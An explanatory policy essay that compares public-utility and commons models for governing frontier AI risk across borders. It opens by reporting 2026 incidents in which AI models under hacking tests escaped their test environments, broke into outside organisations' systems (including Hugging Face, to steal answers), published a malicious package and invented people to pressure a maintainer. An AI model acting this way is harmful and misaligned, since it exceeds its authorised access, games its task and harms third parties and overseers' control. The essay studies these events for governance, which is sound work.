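# Governing AI risks across borders: the public-utility model, the commons model and international institutions

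## What does it mean to govern AI risk as a utility or as a shared resource?

Public-utility regulation and commons governance are two ways of managing something that many people depend on. A public utility provides an essential service, such as water or electricity, and the state limits its market power by imposing special duties on it. In a commons, the users of a shared resource, such as a pasture or a fishing ground, make rules for it themselves and enforce them on one another. Writers on AI policy have proposed versions of both for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Geography complicates these proposals because a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the models, which can do harm in any country with an internet connection.

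### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that AI models had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skill. In these tests, the tester typically hides a piece of information on a practice network and instructs the model to break in and find it. The tester also switches off the filters that would stop an ordinary customer from using the model this way, because the aim is to learn the most the model can do.

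The first disclosures concerned two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were working on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, and their only outward connection was a program that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the problems. Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 separate actions between 9 and 13 July in a timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of it. The only customer content the models opened was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym. They also used four accounts on four other services.

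OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports what it found. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had mistakenly left machines connected to the internet, while the instructions told the models that they had no connection. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Another model got into a company's database with several hundred rows of live data. The models entered the systems of three organisations in all. Anthropic had at first reached only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and withdrew part of its earlier explanation. It had called the incidents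 closer to operational failures, but now judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real.

Other developers had similar news. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) covered Meta's admission in August, and Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, covered Google's in September, which concerned three companies whose servers Gemini had entered in May. Irregular had built the tests in both cases. It described the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue, Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported. (The Hugging Face breach had a different cause.)

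The victims' locations are mostly unknown. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. Anthropic did not publish the names or countries of the organisations its models entered. The case that most plainly crossed a border began in Britain, at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs in July, ten of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Almost all of these came from an Anthropic model and the rest from an OpenAI one. In the worst case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In this case, a British agency was running American models that acted, through an American website, on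 volunteers who might live anywhere.

### Who could act

In the United States, the victim could turn to the police, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general sent to OpenAI on 3 August. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop such tests until it could show that it controlled them. Alabama opened its own investigation later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The letter cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which do not obviously fit a break-in at another company's servers.

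The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is the more natural instrument, but Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, considered it unsettled whether the law applies to a company whose autonomous agent did the hacking. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), a note by the law firm Clyde & Co, expected responsibility to stay with whoever develops, deploys or controls the system, but said it was too early to tell whether anyone had broken the law.

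The European Union hosts neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, but both want access to its market, and its AI Act binds developers who sell there. The European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce that law on 2 August, after the breaches had taken place. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's reach is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same account says the Commission had asked the two companies whether the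 breaches had hit any organisation based in the EU. This matters more than the fines, because a regulator that acts for some 450 million people was relying on two foreign companies to learn whether anyone in its territory was a victim.

Smaller countries have fewer ways to influence a foreign developer. Suppose that one of the 15 systems that ran Anthropic's package belonged to a hospital in Kenya. Kenya could apply its own computer-crime law, but it could not inspect the developer's test environment, halt the tests or threaten the company with the loss of a large market. The political response would also depend on the developer's home country. Schneier wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis."

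In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the activity that produces it. OpenAI, for example, gained knowledge from its test, while Hugging Face paid for forensic specialists and replaced its credentials. An externality is cross-border when an activity in one country harms or benefits people in another. OpenAI created a cross-border benefit when it reported the flaw its models had found to the software's maker, which helps that product's users everywhere. Cross-border harms are harder to deal with because the people affected have different governments. Within one country, the same government answers, at least in principle, to both those who cause the harm and those who suffer it. Across a border, the host state (the country with direct legal authority over an AI developer) answers to the developer's workers, investors and customers at home, but the foreigners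 who are harmed don't vote in its elections.

### Service, inputs and hazard

Arguments about whether AI is "like electricity" or "like a commons" often fail to distinguish between the service, the inputs and the hazard. The service is access to AI, meaning who may use a model, at what price, and who can be cut off. The inputs are what a developer needs to build and run a model, mainly chips, data and energy. The hazard is harm to people who neither built nor bought the system.

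A policy can improve access to an AI service or its inputs without reducing the hazard. A rule that every customer may buy access on fair terms concerns the service. It would not have protected Hugging Face, which was not a customer in the incident, and one of the two intruding models was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Sharing chips more evenly among countries concerns the inputs, and might leave the hazard unchanged or spread it to more test laboratories.

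They affect one another, which is partly why people confuse them. The models at OpenAI used a substantial amount of computing in finding a way out, so limiting that input could in principle have limited the hazard. The service can also help reduce the hazard. Hugging Face's investigators decoded most of the intruder's encrypted commands with the help of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its special-access programme for defenders. Wider access to capable AI helped a victim here, but it can also help an attacker.

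### Two models of control

The utility model is designed for a powerful provider that the public cannot easily do without. It leaves the provider in place but puts it under a regulator, with tools such as licences, price limits and a duty to serve. To govern the risk of an AI model escaping its test environment, an authority would inspect that environment before the test begins and punish the developer if the model gets out.

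In the commons model, the people who use a resource are also the ones who ruin it, and they restrain themselves through shared rules. Each gives up some freedom on condition that the others do too. Applied to the same tests, the model would require developers to agree on how to isolate a model, check on one another, and penalise members who break the rules. Developers did some of this in 2026 without any agreement. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, and then urged other laboratories to do the same. But disclosure was uneven. Irregular told all four developers about the problem in late July, by Constantin's account, but Google did not tell the public until September, after a newspaper had reported the breaches.

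Utility regulation needs an authority that the provider must obey. Commons governance can work with little or no such authority, but it needs users who are harmed by their own overuse and can tell who belongs to the group. Real arrangements mix the two models. For example, a village that manages its own irrigation may still rely on the state's courts.

### Four kinds of goods

Economists classify goods by whether a supplier or owner can easily keep people from using them and by whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else. This classification helps explain where each model usually appears.

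| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a shipload of wheat on the world market | Club good: a satellite network that carries calls only for paying members |
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: tuna on the high seas | Public good: a stable climate |

Utilities generally sell things they can withhold from people who don't pay. A water company can meter a household and shut off its water, and that power over the customer is a large part of why the state regulates it. Commons governance developed mostly around resources that are expensive to fence off and in danger of overuse.

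Technology and law can change which cell a good belongs in. Encryption turns a television broadcast that anyone could receive into a club good. When coastal states claimed fishing rights out to 200 nautical miles, they made it legally easier to exclude others from much of the open sea's fish. In AI, chips are private goods, but the category of a model depends on how it is released. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse any customer, so access is close to a club good until computing runs short and one person's use limits another's. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, it can no longer exclude anyone.

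### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

The best-known argument about common-pool resources is the biologist Garrett Hardin's. In "The Tragedy of the Commons," published in *Science* in 1968, he argued that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." His example is a pasture open to all, where each herder decides how many cattle to keep. If one more cow brings its owner a benefit *b* and does damage *c* to the grass, and *N* herders share the damage equally, the owner gains *b* and loses only *c*/*N*. With ten herders, a benefit of 100 and damage of 300, the owner comes out 70 ahead while the group as a whole loses 200. Every herder has the same incentive, so the herd grows until the pasture fails, even if no one is malicious or foolish.

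Hardin's main worry was population growth, but the essay also applied the argument in reverse to pollution, where people put something harmful into a shared space instead of taking something useful out. The factory owner saves the whole cost of treating the waste but suffers only a small part of the pollution. The incidents of 2026 look more like this version than like the pasture. Hardin's remedies were private property or some form of coercion, ideally "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people it affects.

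A closely related problem is free riding. Unlike Hardin's herder, who takes too much from a shared resource, a free rider benefits from others' contributions without making any. If several laboratories publish reports of their accidents and one doesn't, that laboratory learns from the others without harming its own reputation. If enough laboratories reason this way, none will publish.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom accepted Hardin's arithmetic but disputed that it applied to all commons. Hardin's herders cannot talk to one another, and their pasture is open access, meaning that no rules limit who may use it or how much. Many real commons have such rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew on the anthropologist Robert Netting's study of Törbel, a Swiss village whose inhabitants had shared alpine meadows for centuries. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows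 to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Compliance was easy to check because everyone could see their neighbours' barns and hay. Enforcement also invites free riding, since each villager would rather someone else did the policing, so the village let officials who caught offenders keep half of the fines. From such cases, and from others where cooperation had collapsed, Ostrom drew eight design principles for lasting commons.

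Hardin later conceded much of the point, writing in 1998 that the essay's most serious mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". Ostrom showed that users can govern a commons, not that they usually will, though people sometimes overstate the correction. Ostrom also limited the book's evidence to resources that each lay within one country, used by groups of about 50 to 15,000 people. The book left out situations in which the users could do major harm to outsiders, which is the position Hugging Face was in.

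## How does public-utility regulation work in one country, and what would it do for AI?

Unlike the villagers of Törbel, a utility's customers cannot do the policing themselves, so the state does it for them. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water and that people would "buy it from us on a meter". Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, imagined someone unable to pay the intelligence bill. Altman was describing only how a utility charges, but the law also limits how much a utility can charge, whom it can turn away and which other businesses it can own.

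### Which businesses count as utilities

The founding American case, *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), concerned grain storage. In the early 1870s, much of the Midwest's wheat passed through 14 large elevators in Chicago, warehouses that stored grain between the railway and the ship. Nine firms controlled them and agreed on prices each year. Illinois set a maximum charge and required a licence, and a court fined the firm Munn & Scott $100 for ignoring the law. The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control over it. He wrote that the elevator owners stood at the "gateway of commerce", a phrase he took from their own lawyers, and collected a toll from everyone who passed. Justice Stephen Field objected that this reasoning would let a legislature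 fix the price of almost anything.

American lawmakers later treated railways, pipelines, telephone companies, airlines and banks in similar ways, and at times blacksmiths, wharves and slaughterhouses as well. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, writes that no checklist decided which businesses qualified, but they tended to share certain features. A typical utility provides an input to many other activities. It sells a service, which customers cannot trade among themselves, so a passenger overcharged for a train journey cannot buy it from another passenger the way an overcharged baker can buy wheat from another baker. A typical utility also faces weak competition, because one or a few companies can efficiently meet the whole demand, because the service becomes more useful as more people join (a network effect, as with telephones), or because customers find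 it expensive to switch.

Whether AI belongs in this family depends on the part of the industry. Analysts usually divide it into four layers: chips, cloud computing (data centres that rent out computing power), models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that runs on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia's chips in Microsoft's data centres (Ramzanali and Rajan, *AI Neutrality*, 2026). The cloud fits the description of an essential input most easily. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) points out that Americans already depend on it to file taxes, book medical appointments and bank online.

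### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. This usually happens when starting up is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. If training a model costs $6 billion, two companies that train equivalent models spend $12 billion before serving anyone, and their customers or investors pay for the duplication. The law professor Tejas Narechania argues in *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly* that fewer companies can compete as models become more expensive to develop. This could leave the industry with one provider or a handful.

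Recent experience fits the theory of natural monopoly poorly, at least for models. Rivals catch up with leading public models within months, which should be harder if the leading developers were natural monopolists. The price of a given level of performance has also been falling steeply. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or exceeded the performance of American developers' models with a fraction of their resources.

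Defenders of utility treatment can answer that the law never required a strict monopoly, since the federal government regulated trucking companies and airlines for decades even though they had competitors. They are right, but Congress largely deregulated both industries around 1980 because it expected competition to serve customers better, so the precedent does little to support their case.

A better answer is that the lower layers are concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, note that three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate cloud computing and that a few firms dominate the important stages of chip production. Even a new developer that gives its models away depends on these companies. The cloud companies can favour their own models, or copy what others have built on their servers. In 2019, for example,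 Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source competitor. Cheap and plentiful models therefore weaken the case for treating model developers as utilities much more than they weaken the case for treating cloud companies as utilities.

### Licences and the problem of capture

An entry licence lets a regulator decide who may offer a service. The traditional reason for requiring one is to avoid waste, since two gas companies that lay pipes down the same street together spend twice as much as one would to reach the same houses. A licence also gives the regulator control over the company afterwards, because the regulator can attach conditions and withdraw the licence if the company breaks them.

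Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed something similar for AI on 1 October 2026, modelled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress. Smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, and every charter would need renewal after ten years. Her proposal is a framework, not a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

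Licensing also gives critics their best evidence of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and approved their fares, admitted no new major carrier between 1938 and 1978. Airlines that flew only within California, outside the board's control, charged much less for flights of similar length. An AI licensing board could similarly shelter today's leading developers from newcomers. Jayapal's framework would fund the authority through charter fees from the companies, though a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

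Sitaraman grants that businesses can benefit from utility regulation, but sees this as partly intended, since one purpose of the regulation is to get infrastructure built. Narechania and Sitaraman add that waiting is also risky, because AI companies can use the time to entrench their economic and political power. That is a reason to distrust inaction, but it doesn't show that a licensing board would resist the industry's influence. Their position on licensing also seems to have shifted. The 2023 draft of *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2023) included entry limits and licensing, whereas the utility tools in the published version are separation, non-discrimination (with price regulation) and interoperability.

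### Serving everyone on fair terms

Once licensed, a utility usually has a duty to serve, which means it must accept any customer who will pay the posted price and cannot stop serving a town just because it has become unprofitable. Non-discrimination rules also require it to offer the same terms to customers in the same position. Regulators traditionally enforced this by making companies publish their prices and forbidding them to charge anything else. Without some rule on price, a company could easily evade its duty to serve by accepting a rival as a customer and then charging it a ruinous price.

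AI start-ups have some reason to want such rules. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Anthropic's models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that a few model developers can decide which of the businesses that depend on them succeed. They propose a rule like net neutrality, which forbids internet providers from favouring some websites over others.

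But a duty to serve could make AI more dangerous. A developer that suspects a customer of planning a cyberattack ought to be able to refuse to serve them. OpenAI's special-access programme for defenders also treats customers unequally on purpose. Utility law can accommodate such refusals and unequal treatment, since it compares only customers in similar positions and allows some exceptions. But the regulator would have to judge whether a refusal was a genuine precaution or an attempt to get rid of a competitor, and the company would usually know more about that than the regulator.

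Interconnection rules require companies to join their networks. A telephone company that can refuse to connect calls from a smaller rival will soon take the rival's customers. Regulators therefore required telephone companies to connect with one another, and later to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. The nearest equivalent in AI is a common interface that lets software send requests to any developer's model, so a business could change suppliers without rewriting its programs. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model while each keeps its own data.

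### Separating lines of business

A railway that also owns a coal mine can carry its own coal cheaply and delay a rival's. In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress forbade railways to carry most goods from companies in which they held a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the same idea to AI by separating cloud companies from the businesses that build models and applications. Jayapal's framework would similarly let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

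Separation is easier to enforce than non-discrimination. To prove discrimination, a regulator must examine prices, delays and technical decisions, often with the help of complainants who are afraid of the company they depend on. To enforce separation, it only has to check whether the company owns a business it is barred from owning.

Antitrust law, which punishes companies for abusing a dominant position, does not replace public-utility regulation, because it generally acts after the damage, one case at a time, and American courts have narrowed it. AT&T sold internet lines to rival providers at high wholesale prices while charging its own retail customers little, which left the rivals almost no margin. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to the rivals at all, and so no duty to offer them prices that would let them compete.

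### Setting the price

Where customers have nowhere else to go, regulators sometimes set the price itself. State utility commissions in the United States do this for electricity, and they also approve upgrades to the network, as CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators* describes. The usual method starts from the amount of money the company needs in a year:

*required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)*

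Depreciation is the share of equipment's cost counted each year as it wears out. The last term is the return paid to investors. The regulator tries to set this allowed return at about what investors could earn elsewhere for a similar risk, so that the company can raise money without exploiting its customers.

Suppose an AI company has operating costs of $20 billion, depreciation of $10 billion, taxes of $1 billion and $50 billion invested in data centres and other equipment. If the regulator allows a 9% return on that investment, investors get $4.5 billion and the required revenue is $35.5 billion. If the company expects to process 7.1 quadrillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure a model's use, dividing the revenue by this number gives a price of $5 per million tokens.

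The formula can reward a company for spending too much. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that if the allowed return is higher than the company's real cost of capital, every extra dollar of investment brings extra profit. Suppose the AI company's investors would accept a 7% return. The company needs more computing power, which it can rent for $150 million a year or get by building a data centre for $1 billion that will last ten years. Rent is an operating cost, so customers pay the $150 million and the company makes no profit on it. If the company builds, customers pay $190 million in the first year ($100 million in depreciation and a $90 million return), and investors get $20 million more than they would have accepted. The company would therefore rather build, although renting is cheaper for its customers.

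Economists who looked for this effect among electricity companies got mixed results. Regulators can also refuse to count investments they consider imprudent. But this means second-guessing the company's forecasts, which would be very difficult for AI because estimates of future demand differ enormously. AI companies would also be formidable opponents in such a dispute. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* predicts that they will put capital and regulatory resources into shaping the rates and investment plans of electricity companies, even though they are only customers of those companies.

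A more basic problem is that AI changes faster than regulators can set prices. An American rate case often takes most of a year. By the time a regulator had settled on $5 per million tokens, competitors might be offering a better model for a fraction of that, so the official price would not protect customers. Price control makes more sense for cloud computing, where customers find it harder to switch providers, than for access to any particular model.

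### Would regulation slow innovation?

Cost-based price control gives a company little reason to experiment. If a new method saves money, the regulator passes the saving on to customers at the next review, and if it fails, the regulator may refuse to let the company recover the expense. Roberts (2026) observes in *Why can't utilities innovate?* that every electricity company "wants to be the third in line" for new grid technology.

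Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the most important innovation may happen among the utility's customers. Internet applications grew exceptionally fast, helped by rules that separated them from transmission and forbade discrimination between them. Without such rules, investors may refuse to fund a start-up that a dominant platform could drive out of business. This argument is persuasive for cloud computing but less so for frontier models, where the provider's own research produces much of the progress, and a utility that waited for others to innovate first would give its customers less to build on.

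The caution that Roberts describes slows a company because it fears losing money on equipment, which does not necessarily make accidents less likely. A developer could be very careful about its capital budget and still leave a test machine connected to the internet.

Some critics also fear that regulation would hand the lead in AI to China. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue in *National Security Case for AI* that utility-style rules and a public alternative would instead strengthen national security by keeping the industry competitive and preventing conflicts of interest.

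### Public ownership and public options

A government can also own the provider. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed placing half the shares of the leading AI companies in a public investment fund, according to *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026). The shares would earn money for the public and might carry votes at company meetings. Safer testing would depend on how the fund used those votes, and a government that relied on the dividends might be reluctant to halt a profitable project.

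A public option is a service that the government offers alongside private ones, as a public university competes with private universities. A public cloud could give researchers and small companies computing power at a set price and discourage private providers from overcharging. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) presents publicly governed AI as an answer to a few companies' control of computing, data and models. Several states could in principle own a public provider together.

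### Matching the tools to the layers

Lawmakers have tailored utility regulation to each industry, so Sitaraman asks which layers of AI warrant regulation and which tools suit each. Narechania and Sitaraman had already proposed answers in 2024, and Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) makes similar suggestions for chips and the cloud. The table combines these proposals.

| Layer | Tools proposed |
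|---|---|
| Chips | Subsidies for new factories, preferably ones that add competitors; equal treatment of customers while chips are scarce |
| Cloud computing | Separation from models and applications; equal access at published prices; easier switching between providers; a public cloud |
| Data | Equal access to data that companies sell; shared training through federated learning |
| Models | Equal access for businesses that build on them; a common interface |
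| Applications | Mainly rules on conduct, such as privacy and bias, with more competition as a result of the tools used in the other layers |

Narechania and Sitaraman propose more and stronger tools for the cloud than for any other layer. For the model layer, where most of the danger arises, they propose only fair access and easier switching. That is because they set out to deal with concentrated power, and they say their approach complements direct regulation of harm.

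### How far the tools reach safety

Utility regulators have often left safety to other agencies. When Congress stopped controlling airline routes and fares in 1978, a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, went on enforcing the safety rules. A state commission may decide what the owner of a nuclear power plant can charge, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether the plant is safe to run. Sitaraman's list of the goals of utility law includes reliable service, fair prices and wide access, but not protecting people who are not customers from accidents.

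The licence can do more for safety than the other tools because a legislature can attach almost any condition to it. Under Jayapal's framework, high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress is milder. It relies on private auditors to examine models after training and gives no federal agency a veto over release, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

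A release permit or an audit after training might not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the harm occurred during research and testing, before the developers had offered the models to anyone. They want policymakers to oversee how developers conduct such experiments. A licence could cover this because it applies to the company as well as its products. Jayapal's framework would also place a general duty on companies to identify and prevent systemic risks. The power to order a shutdown would have been less useful in July, because an inspector can use it only after someone has noticed a problem.

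Duties of reliability and security protect outsiders less directly. In 2005, two years after a huge blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the electricity grid compulsory, and these later included protection against hackers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a proposal to designate the cloud as critical infrastructure. This could bring stricter security requirements and make it harder for intruders to break into a data centre and steal a model. But these standards are designed to keep attackers out and the service running, and in the summer's incidents the models themselves carried out the attacks. Regulators can also relax the standards. Ramzanali (2026) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that the federal telecommunications regulator had weakened its cybersecurity requirements just as AI tools began to make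 attacks stronger.

A utility regulator can oversee safety directly, with mixed results. In September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. California's utility commission oversaw both the company's prices and the pipeline's safety. Federal investigators found that the commission had failed to detect the weaknesses in the company's inspection programme. Emails that became public in 2014 showed company executives discussing with the commission which judge should hear one of their rate cases. The commission had the power to punish the company, and fined it $1.6 billion in 2015, but it had been too close to the company and had paid too little attention to the pipes.

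Price regulation could at least help to pay for precautions. In a competitive market, a developer that spends an extra $1 billion a year on secure test facilities has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Under the formula above, a regulator could add that $1 billion to operating costs, raising required revenue from $35.5 billion to $36.5 billion. The regulator would have to check that the company spent the money on safety, because the company keeps whatever it saves between reviews.

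Narechania and Sitaraman also see the lower layers as a place to stop misuse. A legislature could make cloud companies liable for what their customers do, which would push the companies to screen them. Or it could require a licence to use powerful computing. They admit that this could make it harder for new companies to enter the market, which is the problem they set out to solve. Such rules would miss someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines or rents computing from a company in another country.

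## What kind of shared resource is AI safety?

Utility regulation mostly governs access to AI and the chips, data and energy behind it. The commons model seems to fit AI risk more closely, since the villagers Ostrom studied were stopping one another from doing damage. But Ostrom developed it for common-pool resources, which are hard to exclude people from and shrink with each use. Writers on AI have called chips, data, safety research and even risk a "commons", though few of these meet both conditions.

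Chips and electricity are private goods, because one company's use leaves less for others and their owners can easily refuse to sell. Safety knowledge, such as a method for catching a model that deceives its testers, isn't used up no matter how many developers use it. It is a club good while its discoverer keeps it secret and a public good once it is published.

Freedom from AI catastrophe is inherently a public good. If no AI system ever shuts down a continent's power grids, everyone there benefits, including people who did nothing to prevent it. One person's safety also doesn't reduce anyone else's.

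### Public good, managed resource or shared hazard

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that markets will supply too little safety because a developer pays the whole cost of a precaution but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents expected losses of $5 million to the developer and $50 million to everyone else. The developer would lose $5 million on average by adopting it, even though the world as a whole would gain $45 million. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) made a similar argument about training data that makes models safer, but added that the incentive to free-ride depends on how customers respond to safety. A developer recovers more of the cost if its customers will pay for a safer product. That helps less when the likely victims are strangers, as they were in the summer of 2026.

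Blomquist and colleagues see three difficulties with calling safety a global public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the leading developers and their governments may find it easier to avoid blame. Safety rules might also hold back poorer countries that want to use AI for development. And some safety research makes models more capable, so sharing it could spread the danger.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) divides the resources behind AI into five layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and argues that communities of users could manage each as a commons. Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, but the people who clean and document it have limited time. A benchmark, or standard test, loses its value once developers have trained models on its questions. Garrido-Merchán therefore counts a layer as a commons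 if overuse or neglect degrades it in a way that matters for governance.

This test is too broad. A lighthouse would pass it, since it needs a keeper and decays without one, yet economists treat its light as a textbook public good. Garrido-Merchán also concedes that computing power is easy to meter and to deny, so it fails the other half of the definition. In this account, a resource is a commons because of who makes decisions about it. If a group of universities bought chips together and set their own rules for sharing them, it would be reasonable to call that a commons, but the group could still train a dangerous model on those chips.

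In *Design principles for global commons*, the psychologist Paul Stern (2011) asked whether Ostrom's principles could apply to the risks of new technologies, and concluded that most of them could, with some changes. Berge and van Laerhoven (2011), summarising the idea in *Governing the Commons for two decades*, say that a technology creates a "common-pool hazard" when it puts people other than its users at risk.

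Stern acknowledged that global problems differ from a village pasture. In a local commons, most of the damage stays within the group, so a fisherman who takes too much will catch less later. With global problems such as climate change, the people who suffer most are often on another continent or not yet born. Villagers can also learn from their mistakes because grass grows back, but this way of learning doesn't work for a disaster that cannot be undone. *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* (Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2009) had already noted that research on the commons usually concerns cases like Hardin's pasture, while risk assessment concerns cases like pollution.

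A government would act differently under each of these accounts. If safety is an undersupplied public good, the government should pay for more of it and spread the results. If AI's resources are a commons, the government should give users a say in running them and resist private control. If AI is a shared hazard, the government should restrain whoever creates the danger, on behalf of the people exposed to it.

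The disagreement is sharpest over open-weight models. Garrido-Merchán treats publishing a model's parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a commons. Blomquist and colleagues want to limit the spread of capabilities with dangerous uses. Stern's reasoning implies that publication also increases the number of people who can put others at risk.

Stern's account fits the incidents of 2026 best, because the developers put outsiders at risk without asking them. The developers had enough chips, and knowing that a test machine should be disconnected from the internet did not require a scientific breakthrough. But "common-pool" is a misleading name for such a hazard, because one person's exposure to a dangerous AI system does not reduce the danger to others. In economic terms, the hazard is a public bad, and reducing it is a public good.

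### Can the world use up its tolerance for risk?

The term "commons" would be accurate if taking risks used something up. Suppose governments agreed to accept at most a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years. That allowance would be a common-pool resource, because every dangerous experiment would leave less of it for other developers, and without an authority it would be hard to stop anyone from using it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) already proposes a risk "budget" for a single developer, which might allocate more of it to coding ability, which could enable cyberattacks, and less to other skills.

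Such a budget is easiest to calculate with hazard rates. The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time and, if they are independent, across developers. A rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe in that year 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11%. A 10% ceiling over the 20 years corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.105, so ten developers with equal shares could use 0.0105 each over that period.

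*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the loss of human control over AI in this way. It distinguishes the hazard that builds up each month a model is in use from the hazard added by each gain in capability. A developer could therefore use up its share just by running a dangerous model for long enough, without building anything new.

A second version of the argument concerns the public's patience. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one American chemical company harmed the others. This effect grew after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984 and shrank after the industry set up a joint safety programme. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an American industry leader described each operator as "a hostage of each other licensee." *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) extends this to AI, arguing that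 the industry could keep the public's trust and escape a collapse in investment by avoiding a comparable accident.

Both versions identify real reasons to cooperate, but neither describes a resource like a fishery, because a risk budget exists only if someone sets it, whereas a fish stock has a size regardless of what anyone agrees. Developers have barely begun to set risk budgets even for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies and gave almost all the companies less than 10% for defining how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest, with 22%. No company expressed its risk tolerance as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

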